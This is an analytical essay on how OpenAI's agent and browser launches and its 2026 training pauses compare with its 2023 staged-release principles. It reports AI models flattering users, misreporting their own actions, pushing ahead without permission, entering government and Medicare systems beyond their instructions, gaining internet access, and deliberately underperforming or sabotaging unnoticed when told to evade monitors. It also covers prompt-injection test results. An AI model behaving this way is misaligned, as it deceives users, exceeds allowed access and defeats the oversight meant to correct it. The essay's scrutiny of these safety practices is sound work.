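OpenAI has answered demands for firmer rules by arguing that such rules would soon be wrong. In March 2025, it wrote that it had built revision into the framework "to avoid ossifying" as safety methods become obsolete. Altman likewise argued in 2026 that a company has to be ready to change its positions because the future is very unpredictable.

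The framework's short history supports this. If OpenAI had bound itself to the 2023 beta version for ten years, it would now be following some bad rules. In that version, it planned to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Within 16 months, it wrote that reasoning models could gain new abilities without as much training as before, so a rule based on computing power alone would have missed them. It had also lost confidence in its method of scoring safeguards.

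A rule can be exact and still be open to revision. A company can keep a rule in force until it publishes a better one, and then explain the change. OpenAI did much of this in April 2025, when it attached a list of changes to the new version. The need to revise rules doesn't justify setting no level at all, as with prompt injection, because OpenAI can't revise a number it never set. Revision can also remove something that turns out to be useful. OpenAI took persuasion off its list in 2025, and a year later a similar category, called harmful manipulation, was back in the document it wrote for regulators.

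Unpredictability also supports fixed rules that don't depend on guessing the danger in advance. OpenAI adopted one in August 2026 for its own research. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

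This rule has a trigger, a time limit, an action and people responsible for it, and lacks only a public report. It also puts the burden of proof where Brundage wanted it, because work stops unless someone can show that it's safe to continue. The rule covers training and testing inside the company, and none of these texts contains a similar one for products in customers' hands. Such a rule might set the number of successful hijackings in a week at which OpenAI would switch off an agent's ability to buy things.

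## How later agent and browser launches compare with the 2023 terms

OpenAI published no rule for switching off an agent that buys things, but in 2023 it did describe how it meant to release products that act for people. Its texts from that spring contain five terms that outsiders can compare with later launches:

1. Start with a small group, as OpenAI did with the plugin alpha.
2. Widen access as lessons come in. OpenAI planned larger-scale access "as we learn more".
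3. Keep actions constrained. Plugins were supposed to take "safe, constrained actions", and in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* the company expected the default setting of its products to be "quite constrained", though users could change it.
4. Have safeguards in place first. OpenAI wrote that it had built several into plugins before the alpha.
5. Grow more cautious as systems grow more capable. In the February essay, OpenAI wrote that it was "becoming increasingly cautious" as its systems got closer to AGI, and that its decisions would need more caution "than many users would like".

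Most of these terms come from the plugins announcement, and OpenAI never promised to apply them to every later product. They are still a fair standard, because OpenAI presented the plugins launch as an application of its general philosophy, and its later agents can act more freely than plugins could.

Operator, the earliest of these agents, used a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that Operator's model looked at screenshots and worked a mouse and keyboard, so it could use websites that offered no API. Deep research read many web pages and wrote a report. ChatGPT agent combined the two. Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in, and ChatGPT Work does long office tasks across a user's apps and files. A "dot" is a personal agent that keeps running when its owner is away, and ChatGPT Wallet lets it pay for things.

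### Who got each product first

| Launch | First users | Wider access | Lessons OpenAI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 23, 2025 | Pro subscribers in the US | Plus and Team from day 175, through ChatGPT agent | None |
| Deep research, February 2, 2025 | Pro subscribers | Plus and Team after 23 days | None |
| ChatGPT agent, July 17, 2025 | Pro, with Plus and Team over the next few days | Enterprise and Edu after 22 days | Operator's controls, and the tasks people had given Operator |
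| Atlas, October 21, 2025 | All ChatGPT users with a Mac; agent mode for paying subscribers | OpenAI announced its retirement after 261 days | None specified |
| ChatGPT Work, July 9, 2026 | Beta customers, then every plan on desktop, including Free | Plus and Business on web and mobile over the next few days | "What we learned from Atlas", with no details |
| Dots, September 29, 2026, and Wallet, November 13 | Pro and Business Premium for dots; US Pro for Wallet | Gradual for dots; Wallet later for other agents | OpenAI's own use of the model behind dots |

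Operator followed the 2023 pattern most closely. "To ensure a safe and iterative rollout, we are starting small," OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025). It planned to add the cheaper plans "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". That condition is clearer than any OpenAI set for plugins, though it still includes no measure of confidence.

The Pro plan's price of $200 a month kept the group small. The plugin waitlist had let OpenAI ask applicants what they wanted to do with plugins, but the price only limited access to people willing to pay it, who may not have understood the risks any better than other subscribers.

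OpenAI expanded access to deep research much faster, which is easy to defend because the product mainly read things and couldn't log in to sites or work their controls. OpenAI rated it medium risk under the Preparedness Framework, low enough for release. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the product before the Pro launch, but it didn't publish the system card until February 25, the day Plus subscribers got access. By then, Pro subscribers had used deep research for three weeks without being able to read the test results.

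OpenAI announced the rollout schedule for ChatGPT agent on launch day. Pro subscribers would get access by that evening and Plus and Team customers within days, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). If a company sets the second group's date before the first group has started, it can use what it learns from the first group only to delay or cancel the next step. OpenAI therefore loosened the second term here, although it did limit each person's use, to 400 messages a month for Pro subscribers and 40 for the others. Enterprise and Edu customers had to wait until August 8, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

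OpenAI could reply that the small group had been Operator's users, who had tried the browser part of the product for almost six months. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had learned that many of their requests were better suited to deep research. This is a useful finding about demand, much like the one about plugins in 2023. On safety, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened the controls from Operator's preview.

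ChatGPT Work is harder to judge. People on the Free plan could use it in the desktop app from the first day, though SiliconANGLE reported that staff at companies such as Nvidia, Zapier and Virgin Atlantic had already been using it in a beta. It was also built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users, over a million of whom used it for work outside software development. The 2023 texts don't specify whether "start small" applies to each new capability or to each new kind of user. If it applies to capabilities, OpenAI had already done much of its trial, but if it applies to users, people on the Free plan were a new group, since most don't write software.

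With dots, OpenAI went back to a narrower start. It offered them only to adults on two expensive plans, and excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the launch. Companies on the Enterprise plan had to switch on a beta. But according to OpenAI's release notes, using a dot wouldn't count toward a subscriber's allowance for the first month. This is a good way to gain experience quickly, but it also encourages people to rely on the product most heavily while OpenAI is still learning about it. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

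OpenAI therefore kept the first term for Operator, deep research and Wallet, more or less kept it for dots, and loosened it for ChatGPT agent and Atlas. Outsiders can't tell whether it kept the second term, except in the case of ChatGPT agent's preset dates. OpenAI never specified how much it had to learn before giving more people access, so they can't call either 23 days or 175 days too short.

### ChatGPT agent

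ChatGPT agent is the most revealing case because OpenAI changed a lot at once and published detailed test results. The agent worked on a virtual computer run by OpenAI, with a visual browser that it operated by clicking and typing, a text browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to apps such as Gmail. Unlike Browse with Bing, it could fill in forms and use sites the user had logged in to.

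OpenAI called the launch of its agent with a browser "the first time users can ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web". That overstates the change, since a plugin could already book a table in 2023. But a plugin gave ChatGPT only the few functions that a company had chosen to offer. An agent with a browser can press any button on the page, so OpenAI had to set the limits itself.

ChatGPT agent took most of its safeguards from Operator. The agent asks the user before it buys something or sends an email, and it refuses some tasks, such as bank transfers. Users type their own passwords in a mode where OpenAI records nothing. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, a "watch mode" stops the agent if the user goes inactive or leaves the conversation. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an outside catalog, also records that the agent signs each request it sends to a website, which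 lets the site's owner recognize the agent.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and a later one built on o3. The table gives the percentage of cases each handled correctly.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring stray instructions on a web page | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
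| Not fetching private data and then leaking it | 58 | 75 | 67 |
| Asking for confirmation when it should | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92 | 98 | 89 |

ChatGPT agent did better than the latest Operator on one test and worse on four. Some gaps are small enough to be noise, but those for fetching private data and for financial tasks are not trivial. ChatGPT agent could also reach more private data than Operator, so leaks mattered more. Within months, OpenAI had lost some of the progress it made on Operator, which counts against its premise that lessons carry over.

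These percentages don't show how often the agent failed in ordinary use. OpenAI based the web-page attacks in the table on scenarios that its red team had found, and it tested the model without the separate monitors that watch for attacks. It considers the 91% for confirmations an underestimate. Among the most serious actions, the agent asked first 100% of the time for payments and for changes to who can open a file, and 99.9% of the time for important messages. The evidence on exposing sensitive data by mistake is thin, because OpenAI tried only eight high-risk tasks. The agent passed all eight, but a system that fails 30% of the time would do the same about once in 17 attempts.

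Confirmations also have a weakness that the scores don't measure. OpenAI trained the model itself to ask for permission, so an attacker whose hidden instruction can make the agent send an email may also be able to stop it from asking first. The monitors are there partly for this reason.

OpenAI kept three limits that it said it might revisit. The first was watch mode, where OpenAI wrote that any change would depend on its other safeguards and on "what we learn from deployment". The second restricted the terminal to GET requests, and only for images, certain datasets and related information. The 2023 browser was also limited to GET requests, but OpenAI dropped that restriction for the agent's visual browser. Third, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't use the agent to steal what ChatGPT remembered about its user. OpenAI gave no conditions for changing the terminal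 or memory limits.

OpenAI admitted that more tools and more users raised the agent's "overall risk profile", even with the safeguards. A staged release normally changes one thing at a time so the company can tell what caused a problem, but in July 2025 OpenAI gave the agent more abilities and offered it to more people in the same week.

#### The biological rating

OpenAI was more careful about biology than its rules required. It treated ChatGPT agent as High capability under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added classifiers that check every conversation and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

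The evidence was mixed. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. On some other tests the agent scored below o3, apparently because OpenAI was still changing the product while outsiders tested it, and the agent began answering after a single short step.

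OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and the new one was only a little better. OpenAI explained that it chose High because recent improvements could each look minor but together push a model past the threshold. The danger in gradual release is that a company that compares each system only with the last one may approve each one and still end up with a system it would never have agreed to release all at once. OpenAI noticed this and acted before it had proof, in line with the fifth term.

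The High rating was largely unrelated to what was new about the product. The agent scored below High on cybersecurity, and the framework has no category for prompt injection.

#### Altman's "co-evolve" statement

Altman restated the 2023 argument in a post on X on the day of the launch, writing that society, the technology and the "risk mitigation strategy" would need to "co-evolve", as with other new levels of capability. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that a gradual transition allows "society and AI to co-evolve".

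In Altman's version, the safeguards are still changing too. This is probably more honest, because OpenAI couldn't know every attack in advance. But if the safeguards have to develop along with the product, some of them won't be in place before launch.

In 2023 OpenAI had described the stakes as low, while in 2025 Altman asked users to keep them low by not yet trusting the agent with high-stakes tasks or a lot of personal information. He said he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental". His example of a risky request was telling the agent to deal with the emails that came in overnight without asking any questions, since a malicious email could trick it into leaking data. In its launch post, OpenAI invited people to connect Gmail but also advised them to disconnect apps they weren't using.

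The fourth term is easy to meet if it only requires some safeguards on the first day. ChatGPT agent had many, and OpenAI published how well several of them worked, which it hadn't done for plugins. The 2023 texts contain no standard for judging whether these safeguards were good enough.

### How the limits on actions changed

| Launch | What it could do that 2023 browsing couldn't | Main limits | Preparedness rating |
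|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Click, type and submit forms | Approval for orders and emails; watch mode; no banking | At most medium |
| Deep research | Plan long searches and write reports | No logging in or filling in forms | Medium |
| ChatGPT agent | Use logged-in sites, run code and read email in one task | Approval; watch mode; no memory; restricted terminal | High for biology, as a precaution |
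| Atlas | Act inside the user's own browser | No running code, downloading files or installing extensions | None of its own |
| ChatGPT Work | Use apps and files on the user's computer, and run on a schedule | Approval for important actions; a second model checks some of them | Not given at launch, but below Critical |
| Dots and Wallet | Work around the clock, with over 4,000 apps, and pay by card | Read-only when nobody has asked; approval for sensitive actions; a security check for every purchase | Critical for cybersecurity |

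By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had relaxed many of the limits it set in July 2025. A dot, OpenAI's AI agent, has a memory shared between the ChatGPT app and text messages. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also has its own cloud computer and browser. Watch mode can't govern work that an agent does while its owner is asleep. OpenAI had said it might revisit these limits, so it broke no promise, but the launch documents don't connect the changes to anything it learned from ChatGPT agent's users.

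OpenAI did publish evidence that its models had become much harder to trick. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model behind dots resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks in an automated test, up from 96.23%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. The test differs from those of 2025, so the scores aren't comparable with the agent's 67% or 95%. An agent that reads its owner's messages all day also gives attackers many attempts. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who made 330 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, unless another safeguard stopped the attack.

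OpenAI also changed who checks an agent's actions. Operator's safeguards relied on a person watching or clicking "yes". ChatGPT Work has "auto-review", in which one of OpenAI's most advanced models examines important actions before they happen. It blocked every attempt to extract protected data in OpenAI's adversarial tests, including attacks it hadn't seen in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Companies can also approve some kinds of sensitive action in advance instead of one at a time.

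Having a model approve actions can avoid a problem with human approval, which is that people who get fifty requests a day soon stop reading them. But it loosens the 2023 term, under which a plugin acted at the user's explicit request, because a person now sets the limits once and a model decides what falls within them.

OpenAI has kept some of its 2023 caution in how dots behave when they have no assigned task. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that a dot without a task looks for ways to help by reading its owner's apps with read-only tools. One tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice, wrote it, and sent it after he approved. OpenAI made the same distinction in 2023 between a browser that reads and a plugin that acts. It has also limited dots' texting to messages with their owners.

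#### Payments

OpenAI has made one constraint, on payments, stricter over time. Operator asked users to take over when a site wanted their payment details. ChatGPT agent asked for permission, but only because OpenAI had trained it to. With Wallet, the agent never gets the card number, only a token that stands in for it, and every purchase needs a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the user sees the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan.

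A hidden instruction can make a model skip a confirmation question, but it can't supply the fingerprint Wallet requires. The 2023 browser had a similar safeguard because it couldn't submit forms, whatever the model was told to do. Starting small also makes sense for shops and banks, which have to set up their systems to distinguish legitimate agents from fraudulent ones.

OpenAI expects the check to change. Steele reports that the company wants users to be able to delegate more over time. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, June 2026) describes how Codex agents might eventually buy computing services on their own, within limits the user sets. OpenAI and Visa were discussing purchases without individual approval five months before anyone had used Wallet. The plan could still depend on good results from the trial, but OpenAI chose this direction before it had any results.

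### Whether OpenAI became more cautious

The fifth term is the hardest to apply because being more "cautious" can mean either taking more precautions or accepting less risk. As its systems grow more capable, a company can take more precautions without accepting less risk.

OpenAI takes more precautions than it did in 2023. Before releasing Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it made the model pass alignment tests before staff could use it, then limited its use inside the company for a time. It applied what it learned to the public release, which makes Astra the best example in these launches of OpenAI using a small trial to prepare a larger one. It now monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever a customer's agent uses a tool, at what it calls "significant compute cost". In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags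 for serious misbehavior as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is much less clear that OpenAI accepts less risk. In 2023 it offered a browser that could only read, and kept it in beta for months, whereas the agent it offered in 2026 works unsupervised and is built on a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. The company's 2023 texts give no way to compare the growth in danger with the growth in precautions, so there is no firm verdict on this term. However, OpenAI judged that ChatGPT agent's overall risk was higher despite better safeguards, which suggests that the danger grew faster than the precautions at least once.

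Astra also made one of those precautions less dependable. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and launched dots on it on September 29. The day before the dots launch, the company announced that it had scrapped Astra's successor, partly because that model had deceived users about its actions.

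## When OpenAI withdrew a tool, delayed a release or paused training

OpenAI has withdrawn something from users, held a model back or paused training because of a problem with its models at least seven times since 2023. Astra's scrapped successor is one of these cases. Five of the seven came in the summer and early autumn of 2026. In the table, a trigger counts as named in advance if OpenAI had already published it as a reason to stop.

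| Case | Trigger | Named in advance? | What stopped | How long | Reason for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browse with Bing, July 2023 | It could show a page's full text | No | A product | 86 days | User feedback, and respect for robots.txt |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users complained of flattery | No | A version of ChatGPT's model | For good | None, since the older version came back |
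| Long-running model, reported July 2026 | Failures that tests had missed | No | Staff access to an unreleased model | Unknown | New tests and better alignment |
| Training, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | No | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Two weeks, but until August 28 for one large run | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
| Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes | Astra work below new security rules, and parts of the release | 27 days until release | Safeguards judged sufficient |
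| Training, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | No | Training of the most advanced models | Six days | Tighter security and no internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest, and less likely to ask permission | In part | A planned release | For good | None |

### Two withdrawals that began with users

OpenAI switched off Browse with Bing on July 3, 2023, 52 days after opening it to all Plus subscribers. Some users had found they could get past news sites' paywalls by asking it for a page's full text, as Mogg (2023) reported in *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*. OpenAI wrote that it was disabling the feature while it fixed the problem, to "do right by content owners".

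The plugins announcement dealt mainly with attackers and harmful actions by the model, and didn't list paywalls among the dangers. OpenAI had limited the browser to reading so that it couldn't do much harm, but then had to switch it off because it could show users paywalled text. Robots.txt did little to prevent this, since it covers which pages a program may fetch, not how much of them it may show to other people.

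The paywall leak is good evidence for OpenAI's premise that tests before release miss things. OpenAI drew the same lesson, thanking subscribers for their help and adding, "This is why we started with a beta". But OpenAI had kept browsing and plugins open to subscribers even though prompt injection was unsolved the whole time. A paywall leak is easier to act on because anyone can reproduce it in a minute and the publisher it harms will complain. OpenAI promised to relaunch browsing "soon" and left third-party plugins running. Three days after the withdrawal, it gave code interpreter to every Plus subscriber.

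Users also prompted the next withdrawal. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, which made it flatter people and agree with them excessively. Users posted examples, and within three days OpenAI had started restoring the older version. In a review published that May, it admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behavior was slightly off. It had launched the update anyway because its other tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version.

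OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first, but the results were misleading because people enjoy flattery. A staged release reveals only the faults that the first users dislike or that the company measures separately. OpenAI promised in its review to treat behavior problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch even when its other measurements looked good.

### Astra and the summer pause

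The clearest account of a small trial in 2026 is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20. It describes limited internal use of a model that was trained for long tasks and not available to customers. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then used what it had learned to write new tests and improve the model's alignment. OpenAI had promised the same process for plugins in 2023, but this time the first users were its own employees and it published what it learned.

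By then OpenAI was also dealing with the breach at Hugging Face. In response, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

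No published rule required this pause, because the Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than its past actions. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with the August 18 post, in which OpenAI wrote that the first restrictions came "immediately" after the incident. The company may have meant only that some of the security work had begun before the incident, as Brockman said of the more secure sandbox.

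The decision about Astra was different because OpenAI had named the trigger in advance. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all internal use of Astra as an agent. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

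OpenAI acted here before any customer had the model and before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold, which is more caution than the framework strictly demands. But it stopped short of the framework's "halt further development", because Astra work that met the new rules could continue. Three days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would eventually release the model. The tests could still change the date and the safeguards, but OpenAI was already talking as if it would release the model whatever the results.

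On September 1, OpenAI declared in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was therefore never officially both Critical and inadequately protected. OpenAI may simply have done the safety work early, but a company could also avoid a halt by delaying the official rating until it was satisfied with its safeguards.

#### The case for resuming

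In its August 18 post, OpenAI said that before restarting the large training run, it would use smaller runs to study the model's behavior, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It set no score that the model had to reach. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

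OpenAI published more evidence for releasing Astra than for restarting the run. When tested with known tricks for getting around restrictions on hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also used very hard hacking exercises to test whether a model would attack the systems around the exercise instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

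These are big improvements, but OpenAI based the trap on an incident it already knew about. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, said of OpenAI's next model that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Developers therefore need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere, he said. His comment appears in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of responses from British academics.

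OpenAI released Astra in stages from September 3. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported that some cybersecurity customers got it that day, with other paying customers to follow. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got it first so they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small alpha group. This order gave defenders a head start, a more specific benefit than the general "time to adapt" of the 2023 texts. The head start was short, because ChatGPT Pro subscribers were using Astra by September 11, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

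### The September pause and the scrapped model

OpenAI paused training again on September 25. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. But OpenAI later gave another trigger, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story. One of its research models had gained limited internet access in September.

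If OpenAI paused training because of the government websites, it had kept training for weeks after the events and stopped only around the time it made them public. If it paused because of the research model, it reacted quickly, but to a new problem that arose within weeks of its August security work. OpenAI's own explanation is probably right, since it matches the fix, which was to bar internet access.

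When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Nobody outside the company can check whether it is confident, but its October 23 account was more concrete. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It restarted training on October 1, six days after announcing the pause.

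During the pause, OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 28. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission.

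News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. Zeff's report supports Ray's account, because it describes OpenAI as moving on to future models that the company expected to be even more capable.

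This decision is the best example of OpenAI applying a lesson from one system to another. In April 2025 it had ignored its testers' doubts because its other results were good. In September 2026 it had a more capable model and a launch date a few weeks away, but it listened to the researchers who were worried about the model's behavior. It still hasn't published the "bar" the model failed to meet.

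The same episode also casts some doubt on the premise about lessons. On September 1 OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and described it as the product of several long-running research efforts. Four weeks later, the next version had lost some of that progress, much as ChatGPT agent had lost some of Operator's.

#### Public products during the pauses

OpenAI's announcements about the summer pause mention no withdrawal of a public product. Its release notes for September 21 to October 30 list many launches but no withdrawals for safety reasons. On September 29, while training was paused and a day after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI introduced dots and began releasing GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the same series, starting with Pro subscribers.

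OpenAI did close one product, the $200 Pro plan, to new subscribers in early September, but only because it was short of computing power for Astra, as Siddiqui explained. It reopened the plan on September 29.

Launching products during a training pause isn't necessarily inconsistent. A dot runs on a finished model that OpenAI has tested, and a security fault in a research cluster doesn't make that model more dangerous. But people who read that OpenAI had halted development could easily have thought it was releasing less, when it released a lot to subscribers that month.

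### Which models were involved and how long disclosure took

In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions, and some got into other organizations' systems without permission. Where the type of model is known, it was usually unavailable to the public. OpenAI was still testing the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach. The six further cases that it published on September 16 arose in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that they involved unreleased models. News reports about the US government websites refer only to OpenAI "agents".

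In the Australian case, a research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI did not notify the agency responsible, Services Australia, until September 10, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Some of the delay may have been the government's. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

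More cases came out in October. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By October 23, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

By contrast, OpenAI took less than a day to tell the public about its worrying results for Astra. It already had those results, but it has to discover an incident before it can report it. Much of the delay may therefore come from slow discovery rather than secrecy. Slow discovery weakens OpenAI's argument almost as much as secrecy would, because a developer can't learn from small mistakes until it notices them. A company that finds out in September what its model did in June has spent the summer training new models without that knowledge. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring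 and adopted a formal system for reporting incidents, so it should find later cases sooner.

### OpenAI's calls for a slowdown

As the incidents came out, OpenAI began to argue that the whole industry should slow down. On September 16 it wrote that AI companies had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman had told staff a few days earlier that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though he admitted some might refuse. Jakub Pachocki, a leading scientist at OpenAI, supported voluntary pauses until the industry had shared safety benchmarks. In August, OpenAI had asked California to require companies to monitor their most advanced models during training, which would make competitors adopt a safeguard that OpenAI was already paying for.

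OpenAI had already written in February 2023 that developers might have to slow down together. The usual argument against pausing alone is that less careful companies will catch up. Anthropic had made this argument in February 2026, when it weakened its commitment to pause training.

That summer's events were a small test of this worry. OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 2, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Anthropic had paused some training too. Anthropic had its own reasons, and two short pauses are weak evidence of what would happen in a long one. Still, OpenAI paused alone, released Astra within weeks, and didn't visibly fall behind its competitors.

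Governments were less interested in slowing AI development. After agreeing with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

Fortune suggested a less flattering motive. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety. Motives are hard to judge from outside, but OpenAI did more than it needed to do just to look careful. It abandoned a more capable model weeks before launch, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

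### Correction or reaction

Altman said in August that OpenAI had "always said we would take action", and that the pauses therefore showed the strategy working as intended. He has a good case on releases. In 2023 and 2025, OpenAI withdrew something only after users had found the fault. In August and September 2026, it found the problems in its own tests before customers had the models, and in one case it acted on a trigger it had published 16 months earlier.

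The critics have the better case on training, since both pauses came after a model had already accessed systems it shouldn't have. They can fairly call this reacting to harm, even if the second case caused little or no harm. The complaint that OpenAI paused training but left its products alone is weaker. The known incidents mostly came from models in the laboratory, and switching off ChatGPT wouldn't have secured a research cluster. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

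If that is right, OpenAI's 2023 argument had a gap. It was about how quickly to let the public use a model, as if the danger began only at release. In 2026, models that OpenAI hadn't released affected organizations that had never agreed to test anything. A waitlist for customers does not protect those organizations. The WebGPT paper had called for proof of safety during training too, but the plugins announcement left this out.

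The academics who commented on GPT-6.1 Astra mostly agreed with the decision but distrusted how OpenAI had reached it. Barez called it "great news" that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short, but he wanted independent oversight so that these choices don't depend on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step" and asked for enforceable government rules, adding that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

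Earlier in 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, carry out a pilot review of its internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, BNN Bloomberg reported in October. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.
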